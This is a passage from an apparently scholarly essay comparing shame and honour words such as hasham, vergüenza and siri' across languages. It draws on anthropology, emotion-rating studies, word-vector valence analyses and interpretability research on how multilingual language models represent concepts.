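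Earlier studies also found that the English word "shame" is more closely tied to guilt than similar words in other languages. Kollareth and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Alejandra Hurtado-de-Mendoza and others, in which moral transgression and feeling guilty were among the most typical features of "shame" but among the least typical of the Spanish *vergüenza*. They also cite Daniel Fessler, who found that Californians' accounts of shame overlapped with guilt, while accounts of *malu* from Bengkulu in Indonesia did not.

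Kollareth and colleagues conclude that "shame" has more of a moral sense than its supposed translations. But in their first experiment, every non-moral mishap happens in front of other people, while nobody catches the cheat or the thief. *Vergüenza* and *nanakedu* might therefore be about being seen, and might also apply to the theft if the shopkeeper had caught the thief. On either explanation, "shame" and its translations cover different situations, since English speakers readily apply "shame" to undiscovered wrongs. The size of the difference could change with other stories, and the students, most of them young women, may not be representative.

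In a third experiment, the researchers asked 117 students to rate how similar their experience of shame was to other emotions, from 1 (very similar) to 7 (not at all similar). English speakers rated "shame" as close to "guilt", at 1.7, while Spanish *vergüenza* and Malayalam *nanakedu* both scored about 3.3 against the words for guilt in those languages. Spanish speakers rated *vergüenza* 5.6 against happiness, while English and Malayalam speakers both rated their shame words 6.9. Spanish speakers seem to find *vergüenza* less starkly negative, though still far from happy, possibly because the word also covers light embarrassment, which people can laugh about.

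*Vergüenza* has a moral side that these experiments barely measure. In *The People of the Sierra* (1954), the British anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers described an Andalusian mountain town where he had lived. For the townspeople, *vergüenza* was a regard for moral rules and for the opinion of others, and a decent person had it. A *sinvergüenza*, literally "without shame", was a scoundrel. Students who rate how much *vergüenza* someone feels after belching are rating a momentary feeling, whereas Pitt-Rivers was describing a lasting disposition, which people can have without feeling embarrassed at the time.

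### Where a shame word is also an honour word

In some languages the same word covers both shame and the readiness to defend one's honour. Roettger Roessler illustrates *siri'*, a word of the Makassar people of Indonesia, with a case in which a man called Musa wrongs a man called Bora. Bora storms into Musa's house, scolds and threatens him, and demands part of his harvest. Others expect and approve of this anger. If Bora put up with the wrong, they would say that he knew no *siri'*, and his standing would suffer. An English speaker might say that Musa should feel shame and that Bora is defending his honour, but for the Makassar both are matters of *siri'*.

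Anthropologists working around the Mediterranean had already treated honour and shame as parts of one moral system. J. G. Peristiany collected studies from Spain, Greece, Cyprus, Algeria and Egypt in *Honour and Shame* (1965). In his contribution, Pitt-Rivers defined honour as a person's value in his own eyes and in the eyes of his society. A man claims worth, and has honour only if others accept the claim. He must therefore answer insults, as Bora did. In Pitt-Rivers's account of Andalusia, a woman keeps her honour through sexual restraint, and a man's honour depends partly on the restraint of his wife, mother, sisters and daughters.

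Ahmed Abou-Zeid found that Egyptian Bedouin had separate words for two kinds of honour. Individuals and groups can gain *sharaf* by acting well, for instance through generosity or courage. *'Ird* concerns women's chastity. Good conduct cannot increase it, but a woman's misconduct can destroy it for her family. Turkish makes a similar division between *şeref* and *namus*. Urdu *izzat* is broader and includes ordinary respect between people.

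| Word | What it mainly depends on | Can a person gain more of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic *sharaf* | The achievements and reputation of a person or group | Yes |
| Arabic *'ird* | The chastity of a family's women | No |
| Turkish *şeref* | A person's achievements and social standing | Yes |
| Turkish *namus* | Sexual propriety, especially that of women, whose conduct also affects the *namus* of male relatives | Hardly |
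| Urdu *izzat* | The conduct of a person and the family, and the respect others show them | Yes |

The table is simplified, since usage varies by region and class, and Turkish speakers can also use *namus* for honesty in general. Still, it shows that "honour" can be a misleading translation. English speakers once spoke of a woman's honour in the sense of *'ird*, but now rarely do outside phrases such as "honour killing". A woman can also lose *izzat* without doing anything herself, as in an Urdu phrase for rape that means robbing a woman of her *izzat*.

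All five words normally convey approval, so honour words fit the hypothesis of shared evaluation and different descriptive content better than shame words do. But similar valence can hide disagreement about which conduct deserves approval. A Turkish speaker who praises a family for its *namus* and an English speaker who praises a colleague as honourable both think well of someone, but the English speaker may think that a brother should not guard his sister's chastity.

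Psychologists have since used these ideas to define broad types of culture. In an honour culture, people have to claim respect and defend it. In a face culture, respect depends on others and on keeping one's place in a hierarchy. In a dignity culture, every person has a worth that others can't take away. Maitner, DeCoster and colleagues compared eleven countries in *Emotional Functionality Across Cultures* and found that shame was associated with a wish to retaliate aggressively in honour and face cultures, but not in dignity cultures. Bora's anger would fit that pattern. But such a study has to use a word for shame in each language, and if one of those words means something closer to "insulted", part of the difference between cultures could come from the wording.

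In-Mind's *Honor and Emotion* reports that Indian participants valued family honour more than English and European-American participants did. Personal achievement predicted happiness in all three groups, but a family's good reputation predicted it only among the Indian participants.

### Wikan's objection to the pair

The Norwegian anthropologist Unni Wikan criticised the honour-and-shame framework in "Shame and Honour: A Contestable Pair" (1984). She had done fieldwork in a poor quarter of Cairo and in the town of Sohar in Oman. In both places people constantly called things *'eb*, "shame" or "shameful", but seldom talked about honour. *'Eb* condemned a particular act without judging the rest of the person's character, whereas honour, as anthropologists used the term, summed up a person's whole worth. Wikan concluded that the two are not opposites, and that scholars had built a system around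 a pair of words when people regularly used only one of them.

She also thought that anthropologists had listened too much to what men said in public. In Sohar she knew a married woman whose neighbours were aware of her affairs. On the standard account, the woman should have been an outcast. The other women disapproved of the affairs but kept seeing her and valued her kindness and hospitality. Michael Herzfeld had raised a related worry in 1980, arguing that the English labels "honour" and "shame" lump together local terms with quite different meanings.

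Defenders of the framework replied that the pattern does not depend on the words people use for it. David Gilmore, who edited a collection on the subject in 1987, held that Mediterranean societies share a distinctive pattern in which men's reputations depend on women's sexual conduct. This could be true even if nobody in Cairo had a word for honour. But Gilmore's claim about how societies work does not answer Wikan's, which is about the concepts people use and is therefore the relevant one for a study of thick concepts.

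Abu-Lughod's evidence partly supports each side. *Hasham* came up in conversation nearly every day, much like Wikan's *'eb*, whereas "honour" is Abu-Lughod's own name for a network of values that centres on autonomy. But the Awlad 'Ali also link deference to those values, since they despise forced deference. With *siri'*, speakers make the link in their own vocabulary. Wikan is therefore right to object to treating honour and shame as a universal pair of opposites, but the two can still be closely connected in particular languages.

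Researchers who choose words for a comparison by translating English "honour" may get *sharaf* for Cairo and never come across *'eb*. They would then be comparing a word that has some importance in English with one that Wikan seldom heard in Cairo.

### One concept, two concepts or a mistranslation

*Hasham*, *lajja* and the *vergüenza* of Pitt-Rivers's townspeople all name something that people praise, whereas English "shame" most often names a painful feeling. If they are counterparts of "shame", counterparts in different languages can differ in evaluation as well as description, and the hypothesis fails for these words. There are several ways to dispute this conclusion.

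The simplest response is to blame the translation, and scholars have made mistakes of this kind. Abu-Lughod recounts how Richard Antoun, in a 1968 article on Arab women's modesty, used dictionaries to connect the root of *hasham* with the genitals, and took this as evidence that modesty was all about sex. Nadia Abu-Zahra answered that he was relying on "museum words" that villagers either did not know or used differently, and she could not find the sexual meaning in the most authoritative Arabic dictionary. One could similarly argue that *hasham* never meant "shame" and should be translated as "modesty", which often preserves the praise. But "modesty" leaves out both the discomfort and the difference in rank, so it fits the word's evaluation better than "shame" does without fully matching its description.

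Another possibility is that the comparison mixes up a feeling and a disposition. English speakers also approve of a sense of shame, and they ask wrongdoers whether they have no shame. And *hasham* is unpleasant as a feeling. Abu-Lughod once felt dizzy and sick while visiting a strange household, and the people she lived with told her that she had been *mithashma*. If researchers compared feelings with feelings and dispositions with dispositions, much of the contrast in evaluation might disappear. This seems most likely for *vergüenza*, since Spanish and English speakers both reproach people for lacking shame.

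One could also hold that communities share a single emotion but value it differently. Jonathan Haidt argues for a version of this view in *The Moral Emotions* (2003). He builds on Fessler's finding that Indonesians used *malu* mostly when they had broken a norm, but sometimes just when they were near a person of high rank. Fessler calls this second feeling "protoshame" and compares it to the submissive displays of other mammals. Haidt suggests that in hierarchical societies protoshame grew into one broad emotion that includes embarrassment, shyness and modesty. He thinks that in the modern West embarrassment split off, and shame became a painful sense that one's true self is defective.

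Other evidence also points to a common core. In *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016) compared how much shame people would feel in various situations with how much less others would think of them. The correlation between the two was 0.69 in the United States, 0.79 in India and 0.67 in Israel. *Exploring Hindu Indian emotion expressions* (2000) reports that Americans and Indians could recognise classical Hindu displays of emotion, including one for shame or embarrassment.

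But people can share an emotion and still divide it into different concepts. A Bedouin woman who lowers her eyes when her father-in-law comes in loses no one's respect and may gain some. The word *hasham* applies to her, but the English word "shame" doesn't. Since the words cover different cases, it is more natural to treat them as two concepts based on the same emotion. It is then less surprising that people praise *hasham* and dislike shame, because they are evaluating partly different things.

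To find out whether people judge the same conduct differently, researchers would have to describe it without using honour or shame words. They could tell Bedouin and English participants about a young man who puts out his cigarette and falls silent when his father enters, and ask what they think of him. If both groups admired him, they would differ mainly in vocabulary. If the Bedouin admired him but the English participants thought he was cowed, the two groups would disagree about deference itself, and a better translation of *hasham* would not resolve that.

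## Comparing evaluation and description through word ratings and word vectors

An experiment like the one with the young man's cigarette can test only a few words. Word ratings and word vectors cover thousands, and vectors let researchers measure a word's valence separately from the rest of its meaning. But most such studies deal with ordinary vocabulary, and few report results for individual honour and shame words.

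### Splitting a vector into valence and a remainder

To make the split, a researcher first estimates a valence direction in each language. One way is to compare the averages of positive and negative words. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) instead used pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", to study ideas about social class. For valence, the pairs might be "good" and "bad" or "kind" and "cruel". A researcher with ratings for many words can also fit the direction so that each word's position along it is as close as possible to its rating.

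Let d be the valence direction, scaled to length 1, and let w be the vector of a word. Then:

valence: v = w · d

remainder: r = w − v d

The dot has the same meaning as in the formula for cosine similarity, and v is how far the word lies along the valence direction. The product v d is the word's projection, the part of its vector along that direction, and r is the remainder after subtracting it. Comparing two words means comparing their valences and, separately, taking the cosine similarity of their remainders.

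In the following invented example, each word has three numbers and the first is its valence, so d = (1, 0, 0).

| Word | Vector | Valence | Remainder | Overall similarity to "shame" | Similarity of remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shame | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.6 | (0, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| term A | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0 |
| term B | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0.28 | 1 |

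Term A shares only its valence with "shame". Term B shares everything except valence, and is as positive as "shame" is negative. The hypothesis predicts pairs like "shame" and A, while a pair like "shame" and B would count against it. Yet A and B are about equally similar to "shame" overall. The reason is that for vectors of length 1, like these, overall similarity is a sum:

cosine(w₁, w₂) = v₁v₂ + r₁ · r₂

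For A the two parts are 0.36 and 0, and for B they are −0.36 and 0.64. The total does not determine the parts, so an overall similarity score is not enough to test the hypothesis. With real vectors, the total probably depends mostly on the remainder, because valence is only one direction among hundreds.

### How people in different cultures rate the same concepts

The psychologist Charles Osgood directed the largest study of such ratings in the twentieth century, and published it with William May and Murray Miron as *Cross-Cultural Universals of Affective Meaning* (1975). *Cultural variations in sentiments* (Heise, 2014) explains that the researchers built their rating scales from local words instead of simply translating English scales. In each of 21 communities, they collected adjectives that local people associated with 100 familiar concepts, such as mother, danger and thunder. Local people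 then supplied opposites for the adjectives, which gave 50 scales in each language. Two hundred teenage boys in each community rated the 100 concepts on these scales. A factor analysis, which finds scales that rise and fall together, produced three main dimensions: evaluation (good to bad), potency (powerful to powerless) and activity (lively to quiet). All three appeared in every community, and in nine more that joined later.

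This is strong evidence that people everywhere sort things into good and bad, but they may not sort them in the same way. De Deyne, Cabana and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-linguistic Study into the Contribution of Affective Connotation*, give the example of "fat", which has a negative connotation in English that its Chinese counterpart lacks.

Osgood's team also had 40 boys in each community rate a longer list of 620 concepts. The project later lost its data, but Heise had bought a printout of the results for 17 cultures at the university bookshop in 1978, and he eventually digitised it. For each pair of cultures, he correlated the ratings across concepts:

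| Dimension | Lowest correlation between two cultures | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.38 (all other pairs at least 0.51) | 0.90 |
| Potency | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Activity | −0.18 | 0.80 |

So these cultures agreed more about how good things are than about how powerful or lively they are, but they still disagreed about particular concepts. On a scale from −3 to 3, boys in Yucatán gave "storekeeper" an average evaluation of 1.9, and boys in communist Yugoslavia gave it −0.8. Iranian boys rated "God", "prayer" and "capitalism" at least 2.5 points higher than Yugoslav boys did. Evaluations of honour and chastity may well differ in the same way, since these concepts also depend on institutions and beliefs that some communities have and others lack. The high correlations mostly reflect concepts like mother and hunger, which mean much the same to people who live very differently.

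There are other reasons not to extend the result to honour and shame. All the raters were teenage boys, whereas the norms of *hasham* and *lajja* are strictest for girls and women. Researchers also left out concepts that were too inflammatory to present in a given community, so seven of the cultures have no rating for "homosexual". The ratings therefore probably omit some of the sharpest moral disagreements. Finally, the evaluation dimension combines scales such as nice–awful, sweet–sour and good–bad. Ratings on these scales are similar for most concepts, but for some, including shame, pleasantness and approval can differ.

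### Which emotion words people find alike

Researchers can also study valence without asking people about it. In 1997, the anthropologists A. Kimball Romney, Carmella Moore and Craig Rusch compared 15 common emotion terms in English and Japanese. Students judged only how similar in meaning the terms in their own language were, according to *Is an Emotion the Same by Any Other Name?*, an account by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded the work. The researchers then used a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to turn the judgements into a map on which similar terms lie close together. The main dimension ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and the second from passive to active.

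Most terms had nearly the same position in both languages, but "shame" was further towards the unpleasant end than its Japanese counterpart *hazukashii*. Romney's team thought this reflected "a genuine difference in the meanings of the two words". *Hazukashii* also covers milder cases, such as embarrassment and shyness, so the difference in valence may partly result from a difference in descriptive content.

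De Deyne and colleagues used a similar approach with 81 abstract nouns, including "honor" and "pride", in English, Spanish and Mandarin. For each noun, participants picked the most closely related words from lists of the other nouns. Valence was again the main dimension in all three languages. The nouns' positions on this dimension correlated at 0.95 between English and Spanish and at 0.93 between English and Mandarin. The full patterns of similarity correlated less strongly, at 0.80 and 0.75.

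Of the studies of human judgement, this one comes closest to the predicted pattern, with more agreement about valence than about overall meaning. But the two sets of correlations are not directly comparable. De Deyne and colleagues rotated the Spanish and Mandarin maps to fit the English one, which raises the agreement between positions. Each position also draws on a noun's relations to all the others, so it is less noisy than a single similarity between two nouns. The researchers also used only nouns for which more than 60% of translators agreed on an equivalent, which would exclude many words like *hasham*.

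They also found that abstract words whose valence ratings differed more between two languages also differed more in how they related to other words. For instance, "temper" seems more negative in English than its counterpart does in Mandarin. But valence affects which words people find related, so a difference in valence would change those relations even if the descriptive content were identical. The finding therefore does not establish that evaluation and description change together, as critics of separability would expect.

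Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 57 emotion concepts. The ratings in the two languages correlated at 0.72, and in both languages positive and negative emotions formed separate clusters. Within the negative cluster, the Korean word for "unhappiness" was close to anger and exasperation, while the English word was close to despair and hopelessness. This is what we would expect from the hypothesis, since both words are negative but seem to describe different states.

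Other results in the same study fit less well. Korean speakers rated some pairs with opposite valence, such as happiness and regret, as moderately similar, so valence may divide Korean emotion concepts less sharply. English speakers rated guilt and shame as more alike than Korean speakers did, which agrees with what Kollareth and colleagues found for Spanish and Malayalam. Kwon and colleagues chose their concepts in English and had them translated, so the list contains no emotions that only Korean has a word for.

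*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) suggests the opposite for people's own feelings. It compared reports of emotional experience from English and Japanese surveys. The correlation between the two groups exceeded 0.9 for many specific emotions, including fear, amusement and sadness, but was only 0.74 for valence and close to zero for arousal (how calm or excited people felt). If words followed the same pattern, the hypothesis would be backwards, because the specific label would be shared and the valence would vary.

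The findings may not really conflict, since these participants reported how they felt, not what words mean. Two people can agree that something frightened them but disagree about whether the fright was pleasant. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that valence is always the more basic and more widely shared part of an emotion.

### Shared names and shared neighbours

*From Text to Thought* explains that a word colexifies two concepts if it expresses both. For example, English "funny" colexifies "humorous" and "odd", and Russian *ruka* colexifies "arm" and "hand". Words often colexify concepts that speakers find similar, so the number of languages that colexify two concepts roughly measures how similar they are.

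In 2019, Joshua Conrad Jackson and others used this measure to compare emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. They found that language families group emotions differently, and that nearby families group them more similarly. Persian, for example, has a word for both grief and regret, whereas a dialect of Dargwa, spoken in the Caucasus, has one for both grief and anxiety. In all the families, however, the groupings depended mainly on valence and on how physically activating the emotions are. The Persian and Dargwa words, for instance, both combine grief with another negative emotion.

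The sample is broad, but colexification is a coarse measure because a word counts as having two senses even if speakers hardly ever use one of them. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) found in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* that a measure based on colexification did much worse than word vectors at predicting how people rate the similarity of Dutch words and their English translations.

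Their own measure compares the neighbourhoods of words. To see how well "beautiful" matches French *beau*, they find the 100 words closest to "beautiful" in English vectors. These include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with cosine similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. They then look up how close the French translations of those words are to *beau*, which gives 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 for these three. The correlation between the English and French lists of similarities measures how well the words match in that direction. They repeat the procedure from French to English and average the two correlations. This works even though the English and French vectors are in separate spaces.

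Thompson and colleagues applied the measure to 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers, times and close relatives matched best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84, while "sad" scored 0.32. English words scored 0.53 on average when the researchers compared vectors trained on two different collections of English text, so even a perfect translation would not score near 1.

Words matched better between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, as measured by 92 non-linguistic traits. One would expect this if ways of living shape meanings. But the researchers found no reliable link with cultural similarity for emotion words alone. That may be because there were too few emotion words, or because the traits, which include how people get their food and organise marriage, don't capture what makes emotion words differ.

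In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, a related analysis of 35 languages, Lewis et al. (2023) found that abstract meanings vary more than concrete ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues found no such difference. This disagreement matters for honour and shame, which are abstract, but both studies found that meanings vary with cultural distance.

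Neither study separates valence from description. A low score for a pair of words could mean that they describe different things, or that one is more favourable than the other. Thompson and colleagues mention that English "impressed" is clearly positive, while Italian *impressionato* is more negative. Their scores are good evidence that dictionary equivalents differ in meaning, but they don't show whether the difference is in valence or description.

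### Words for good and bad in every language

Another way to compare languages is to ask whether they all have words for "good" and "bad". The linguist Anna Wierzbicka holds that they all do. She and Cliff Goddard developed the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM), a theory that all languages share a small set of meanings that cannot be defined in simpler terms. These meanings, called semantic primes, include "good", "bad", "people", "want" and "because". In her retrospective *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, Wierzbicka recalls how linguists tested the proposed primes against more and more languages and kept adding to the list until 2014, when it reached 65.

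NSM linguists use the primes to define other words without relying on concepts that only English has. A rough definition of feeling ashamed might be "someone feels something bad because this someone thinks that other people can think something bad about them". The first "bad" describes the unpleasant feeling and the second describes other people's disapproval, whereas a valence rating would merge the two. A definition of *hasham* could likewise combine feeling something bad with other people thinking something good.

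If definitions of this kind worked for all thick words, description and evaluation would be separable. McDowell would expect the definitions to fail on new cases.

Counterexamples to the universality claim are hard to find because a prime is supposed to be the primary meaning of a word. When a language's word for "good" also means "beautiful" or "healthy", a defender can reply, perhaps often correctly, that these are separate senses. NSM Approach, the programme's website, summarises a thesis on words of value in 15 languages, including Arabic and Thai. Its author found that in many of them the word for "bad" has a narrower range than the word for "good", and that "right" does not stand for a concept independent of particular languages. If so, a thin concept such as "right" need not be universal.

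Even if every language has a word for "good", communities may apply it to different things. Wierzbicka's claim implies that Awlad 'Ali Bedouin and English speakers can both call deference good or bad, but not that they will agree about it.

### Valence directions in English, Polish and French

If speakers of different languages share a scale from good to bad, the valence directions in their languages' word vectors should be similar. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tested this in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (May 2026). They used published lists of words that people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance (how much control a person has), though the French list has no dominance ratings. They kept the words that also had vectors, which were 13,541 of the 13,915 in English, 3,584 of the 4,905 in Polish and 993 of the 1,031 in French.

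Vectors trained separately on two languages have unrelated coordinates. Sikora and colleagues therefore used vectors that other researchers had aligned by rotating one language's space onto another's. The rotation brings known translations, such as "dog" and Polish *pies*, as close together as possible without changing the distances between words of the same language.

The researchers then fitted a direction to each set of ratings. In the simplest version, which they used to compare languages, each number gⱼ in the direction g is proportional to

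cⱼ / sⱼ

where cⱼ is the correlation between the j-th number of the word vectors and the ratings, and sⱼ is that number's standard deviation. A number that tends to be high in positive words and low in negative ones thus gets a large positive weight. After scaling both directions to length 1, they took the cosine similarity between them.

They ran two permutation tests, which repeat an analysis on shuffled data to see what chance alone would produce:

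- To test whether two directions were more alike than chance, they shuffled the ratings among the words of each language and fitted the directions again, 1,000 times. For every pair of languages and every kind of rating, no shuffle produced a similarity as high as the real one.
- To test whether two directions differed, they pooled the words of both languages, shuffled the language labels and fitted one direction to each mixed group. If language made no difference, the real similarity should be about as high as the similarity between these groups. A lower one could reflect a difference in meaning, but also a difference in which words the two lists happen to contain.

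Finally, they drew new samples of words from each list to see how much the similarity would vary. This gave the following 95% intervals:

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | no French ratings |

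These similarities are high, since two random directions in a 300-dimensional space would almost always have a similarity between −0.2 and 0.2. But the directions are far from identical, because a similarity of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees and one of 0.70 to about 46 degrees.

Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared across languages and that arousal and dominance differ more. The English and Polish results support this, but the intervals for valence and arousal are almost the same for Polish and French, and they overlap for English and French. The conclusion therefore rests largely on one pair of languages. The low values for French could also come from its short word list, since a direction fitted to fewer words is less precise, which lowers the similarity.

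### How much the alignment explains

The alignment produces some of the similarity. A rotation that brings "good" and "bad" close to their Polish translations also brings the line between them close to its Polish counterpart. This can make two existing valence directions look more alike than they would after a rotation fitted only to, say, the names of tools and animals. The rotation cannot create a valence direction in a language that lacks one, because it doesn't change how the words of a language relate to each other.

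This makes the comparison between valence and dominance more informative than the valence figure alone. Both ratings use the same alignment between English and Polish, yet the result for valence is much better. Part of the gap could still come from the ratings, since the fitted directions predicted dominance less accurately than valence in both languages.

*Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) provides a check that does not depend on alignment, because it reports directions fitted separately to English, Polish and Spanish vectors. The Polish vectors have 800 dimensions and the English ones 300, so they cannot have shared a space. The main direction in each language clearly tracked the emotional ratings. This supports the view that each language has its own valence direction, though it can't show how similar the directions are. The words furthest towards the positive end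 in English include "elegant" and "lovely", which suggests a scale of what is attractive or pleasant more than one of moral approval.

### What the remaining differences contain

Sikora and colleagues also compared the directions by subtracting one from the other and grouping the words closest to the result. For dominance, the Polish side had words such as "ruler" and "terrorist", and the English side had "kitchen", "toilets" and "meals". They read this as a contrast between sweeping power and control over everyday life.

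Many groups had nothing to do with emotion, including some made up of Polish towns, American counties or surnames from Quebec. One of the English groups for valence contained "unblocked", "indeffed" and what looks like a username. This is jargon Wikipedia editors use for account suspensions, and it probably appears because the vectors come from Wikipedia text. Place names are easy to recognise as artefacts, but the group around "accusation" and "suspicion", on the English side of the same comparison, is harder to judge. It might reflect a difference in how people evaluate accusations or only a difference in what Polish and English texts discuss.

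Another group in the comparison of English and Polish valence is more relevant to thick concepts. It includes the English words "pretentious", "arrogant", "overbearing" and "pompous", and lies towards the Polish side, which means that these words get a less negative score from the Polish valence direction than from the English one. They all criticise people for claiming more than their due, so the gap could reflect a difference in evaluation that the high overall similarity hides. It could equally be another artefact. To find out, one would have to ask Polish and English speakers about the same behaviour.

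### From directions to thick words

Two languages can have identical valence directions even if counterpart words lie at different points along them. English and Arabic might share a scale from good to bad, with *hasham* near the top and "shame" near the bottom. The study by Sikora and colleagues therefore supports the common scale that the hypothesis requires, but does not test whether honour and shame words have similar positions on it. It also covers three European languages with long histories of contact, a poor sample for a claim about cultures in general.

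This method does not test the other half of the hypothesis, that the descriptive content differs. Arousal and dominance ratings also measure a word's emotional quality, and neither records whom one owes *hasham* to or which conduct *namus* concerns. Testing that half would require removing the valence part from the vectors of counterpart words and comparing what remains, as in the invented example.

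The method would have practical problems. In English, words' positions along the fitted valence direction correlated with their ratings at 0.73, so the direction accounts for just over half of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest is noise, but some is probably valence that a single direction does not capture, and this would stay in the remainder. (The French figures match the English ones to three decimal places, probably because of a copying error.) The alignment also depends on words with known translations, so its accuracy is harder to check for a word like *lajja*, which has several partial translations but no exact one.

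De Deyne and colleagues found a related problem in aligned vectors from the same source. Cosine similarities between the vectors of abstract nouns correlated only moderately with human judgements of relatedness, from 0.42 in Mandarin to 0.55 in English. Valence, the main dimension in the human judgements, did not correlate with either of the two main dimensions of the vectors. These results confirm that overall similarity between word vectors is a bad guide to whether people evaluate things alike. They are consistent with the later finding that one can fit a valence direction to such vectors, since that direction need not be one of the main dimensions.

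In October 2024, Matteo Colombo and Giovanni Cassani gave a talk on whether thick terms differ from other emotionally charged words in English, Dutch and Italian. According to the abstract, which Alexander Max Bauer posted on *The Experimental Philosophy Blog*, they used computational models and behavioural data, and found that thick terms have characteristic properties that their valence ratings do not explain. Their examples range from "courageous" to "smelly", so the class includes many terms outside ethics. If the finding holds, valence alone is not enough to characterise thick terms, even within one language. The finding does not establish whether the unexplained properties reflect descriptive content, or whether that content differs between Dutch and Italian.

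These studies also all use older, fixed word vectors. *Lajja* would have the same position on the valence direction whether the writer meant a boy's humiliation or a woman's modesty. A language model's hidden states can differ between such uses.

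## Whether multilingual models share concepts, and what happens to words without a translation

Comparing a model's hidden states for *lajja* and "shame" reveals little unless the model has a concept space shared across languages. Most evidence for such a space comes from experiments that inspect or alter a model's internal workings while it translates single words.

### Reading the middle layers as words

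A model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word) by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. A higher result means a more probable token. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply the same step to an earlier layer's hidden state to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there, a technique called the logit lens.

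In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens, which converts each layer's internal state into a next-word prediction, to study Llama 2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the Chinese translation of *fleur* ("flower"). The first 40 of the largest version's 80 layers gave no sensible predictions. From about layer 41 to layer 70, English words such as "flower" were the most probable, although the prompts contained no English. The correct Chinese words became the most probable only in the last ten layers. The researchers saw much the same pattern when the model had to fill a gap in a sentence, and when they used German, French or Russian.

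Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw much more English. They think it is too simple to conclude from these results that the model translates everything into English and back. The logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that bears on the next token, and in the middle layers that part was small. By their measure, these states overlapped with the vectors for output tokens only about a fifth as much as those vectors overlap with each other.

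### Swapping hidden states between prompts

A word that researchers can read off a middle layer might play no part in producing the answer. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, therefore used activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and watching how the output changes. They gave a small version of Llama 2 one prompt that asked for "book" to go from German into Italian, and another that asked for "lemon" to go from French into Chinese. Then they copied the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time:

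| Layer of the copied state | What the model produced |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬, Chinese for "lemon" |
| 12 to 16 | *limone*, Italian for "lemon" |
| 17 to 31 | *libro*, Italian for "book" |

A state from an early layer made no difference. One from a middle layer changed the output language but not the concept, and one from a late layer changed both. The model evidently determines the output language a few layers before it determines the concept.

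There are two ways to explain this. The model might represent the concept of a book separately from any language. Or it might have a German concept of a book and an Italian one, and have learned how to get from one to the other. To decide between these, the researchers averaged hidden states across languages. Suppose the state for a concept is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l. The average over several languages is then

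c + (average of the language parts)

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language were mixed together, the average should be a muddle that the model can't use.

They averaged the states for a word like "book" over prompts with five different input languages and put the result into the prompt for translating from French into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "book" and gave it a higher probability than when the state came from a single language. Several other models behaved the same way, including Aya 23, which its developers built to be multilingual. The model could also write a definition from an averaged state, and these definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as the ones it wrote when given the word itself.

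In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages and traced its features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers can link to a meaning. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language.

### How early the shared space appears, and how good it is

In the averaging experiment, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the output language, so the Chinese word itself may have helped. In *When Meanings Meet*, Felicia Körner and others avoided this problem by leaving both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They tested 26 of the copies of EuroLLM, a small model, that its developers had saved throughout training.

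For most pairs of languages, patching in an averaged state gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones, even early in training. The researchers also patched in states from a prompt that only repeated an English word. If EuroLLM had first formed English concepts and attached other languages to them later, these English states should have worked much better than the averages at first. They did slightly better early on when the output was English, but when it was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the averages and sometimes worse.

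Native speakers then checked the model's answers. Patched translations were least accurate for rare words. Wrong translations were often near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", and the errors used broader terms more often than narrower ones.

Some of the apparent improvement came from a change of sense. Patching changed the answer for French *avocat* from "avocado" to "attorney", and for Spanish *mañana* from "morning" to "tomorrow". Averaging keeps the sense that most of the languages share and drops the others, so it would hide the differences that matter for thick concepts. If one averaged *lajja* with "shame" and *vergüenza*, the praise of a woman's modesty would probably be among the first things to disappear.

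Translations may also have helped to create the shared space. EuroLLM's training text, unlike mBERT's, included parallel texts. In the last tenth of training, its developers switched from translations mainly to and from English to translations among many languages, and accuracy improved, especially for languages with less data. A model trained on translations can also learn translators' habits. If translators usually write "shame" for *lajja*, the model may learn to represent the two words alike even if their speakers mean different things by them.

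### What the test words leave out

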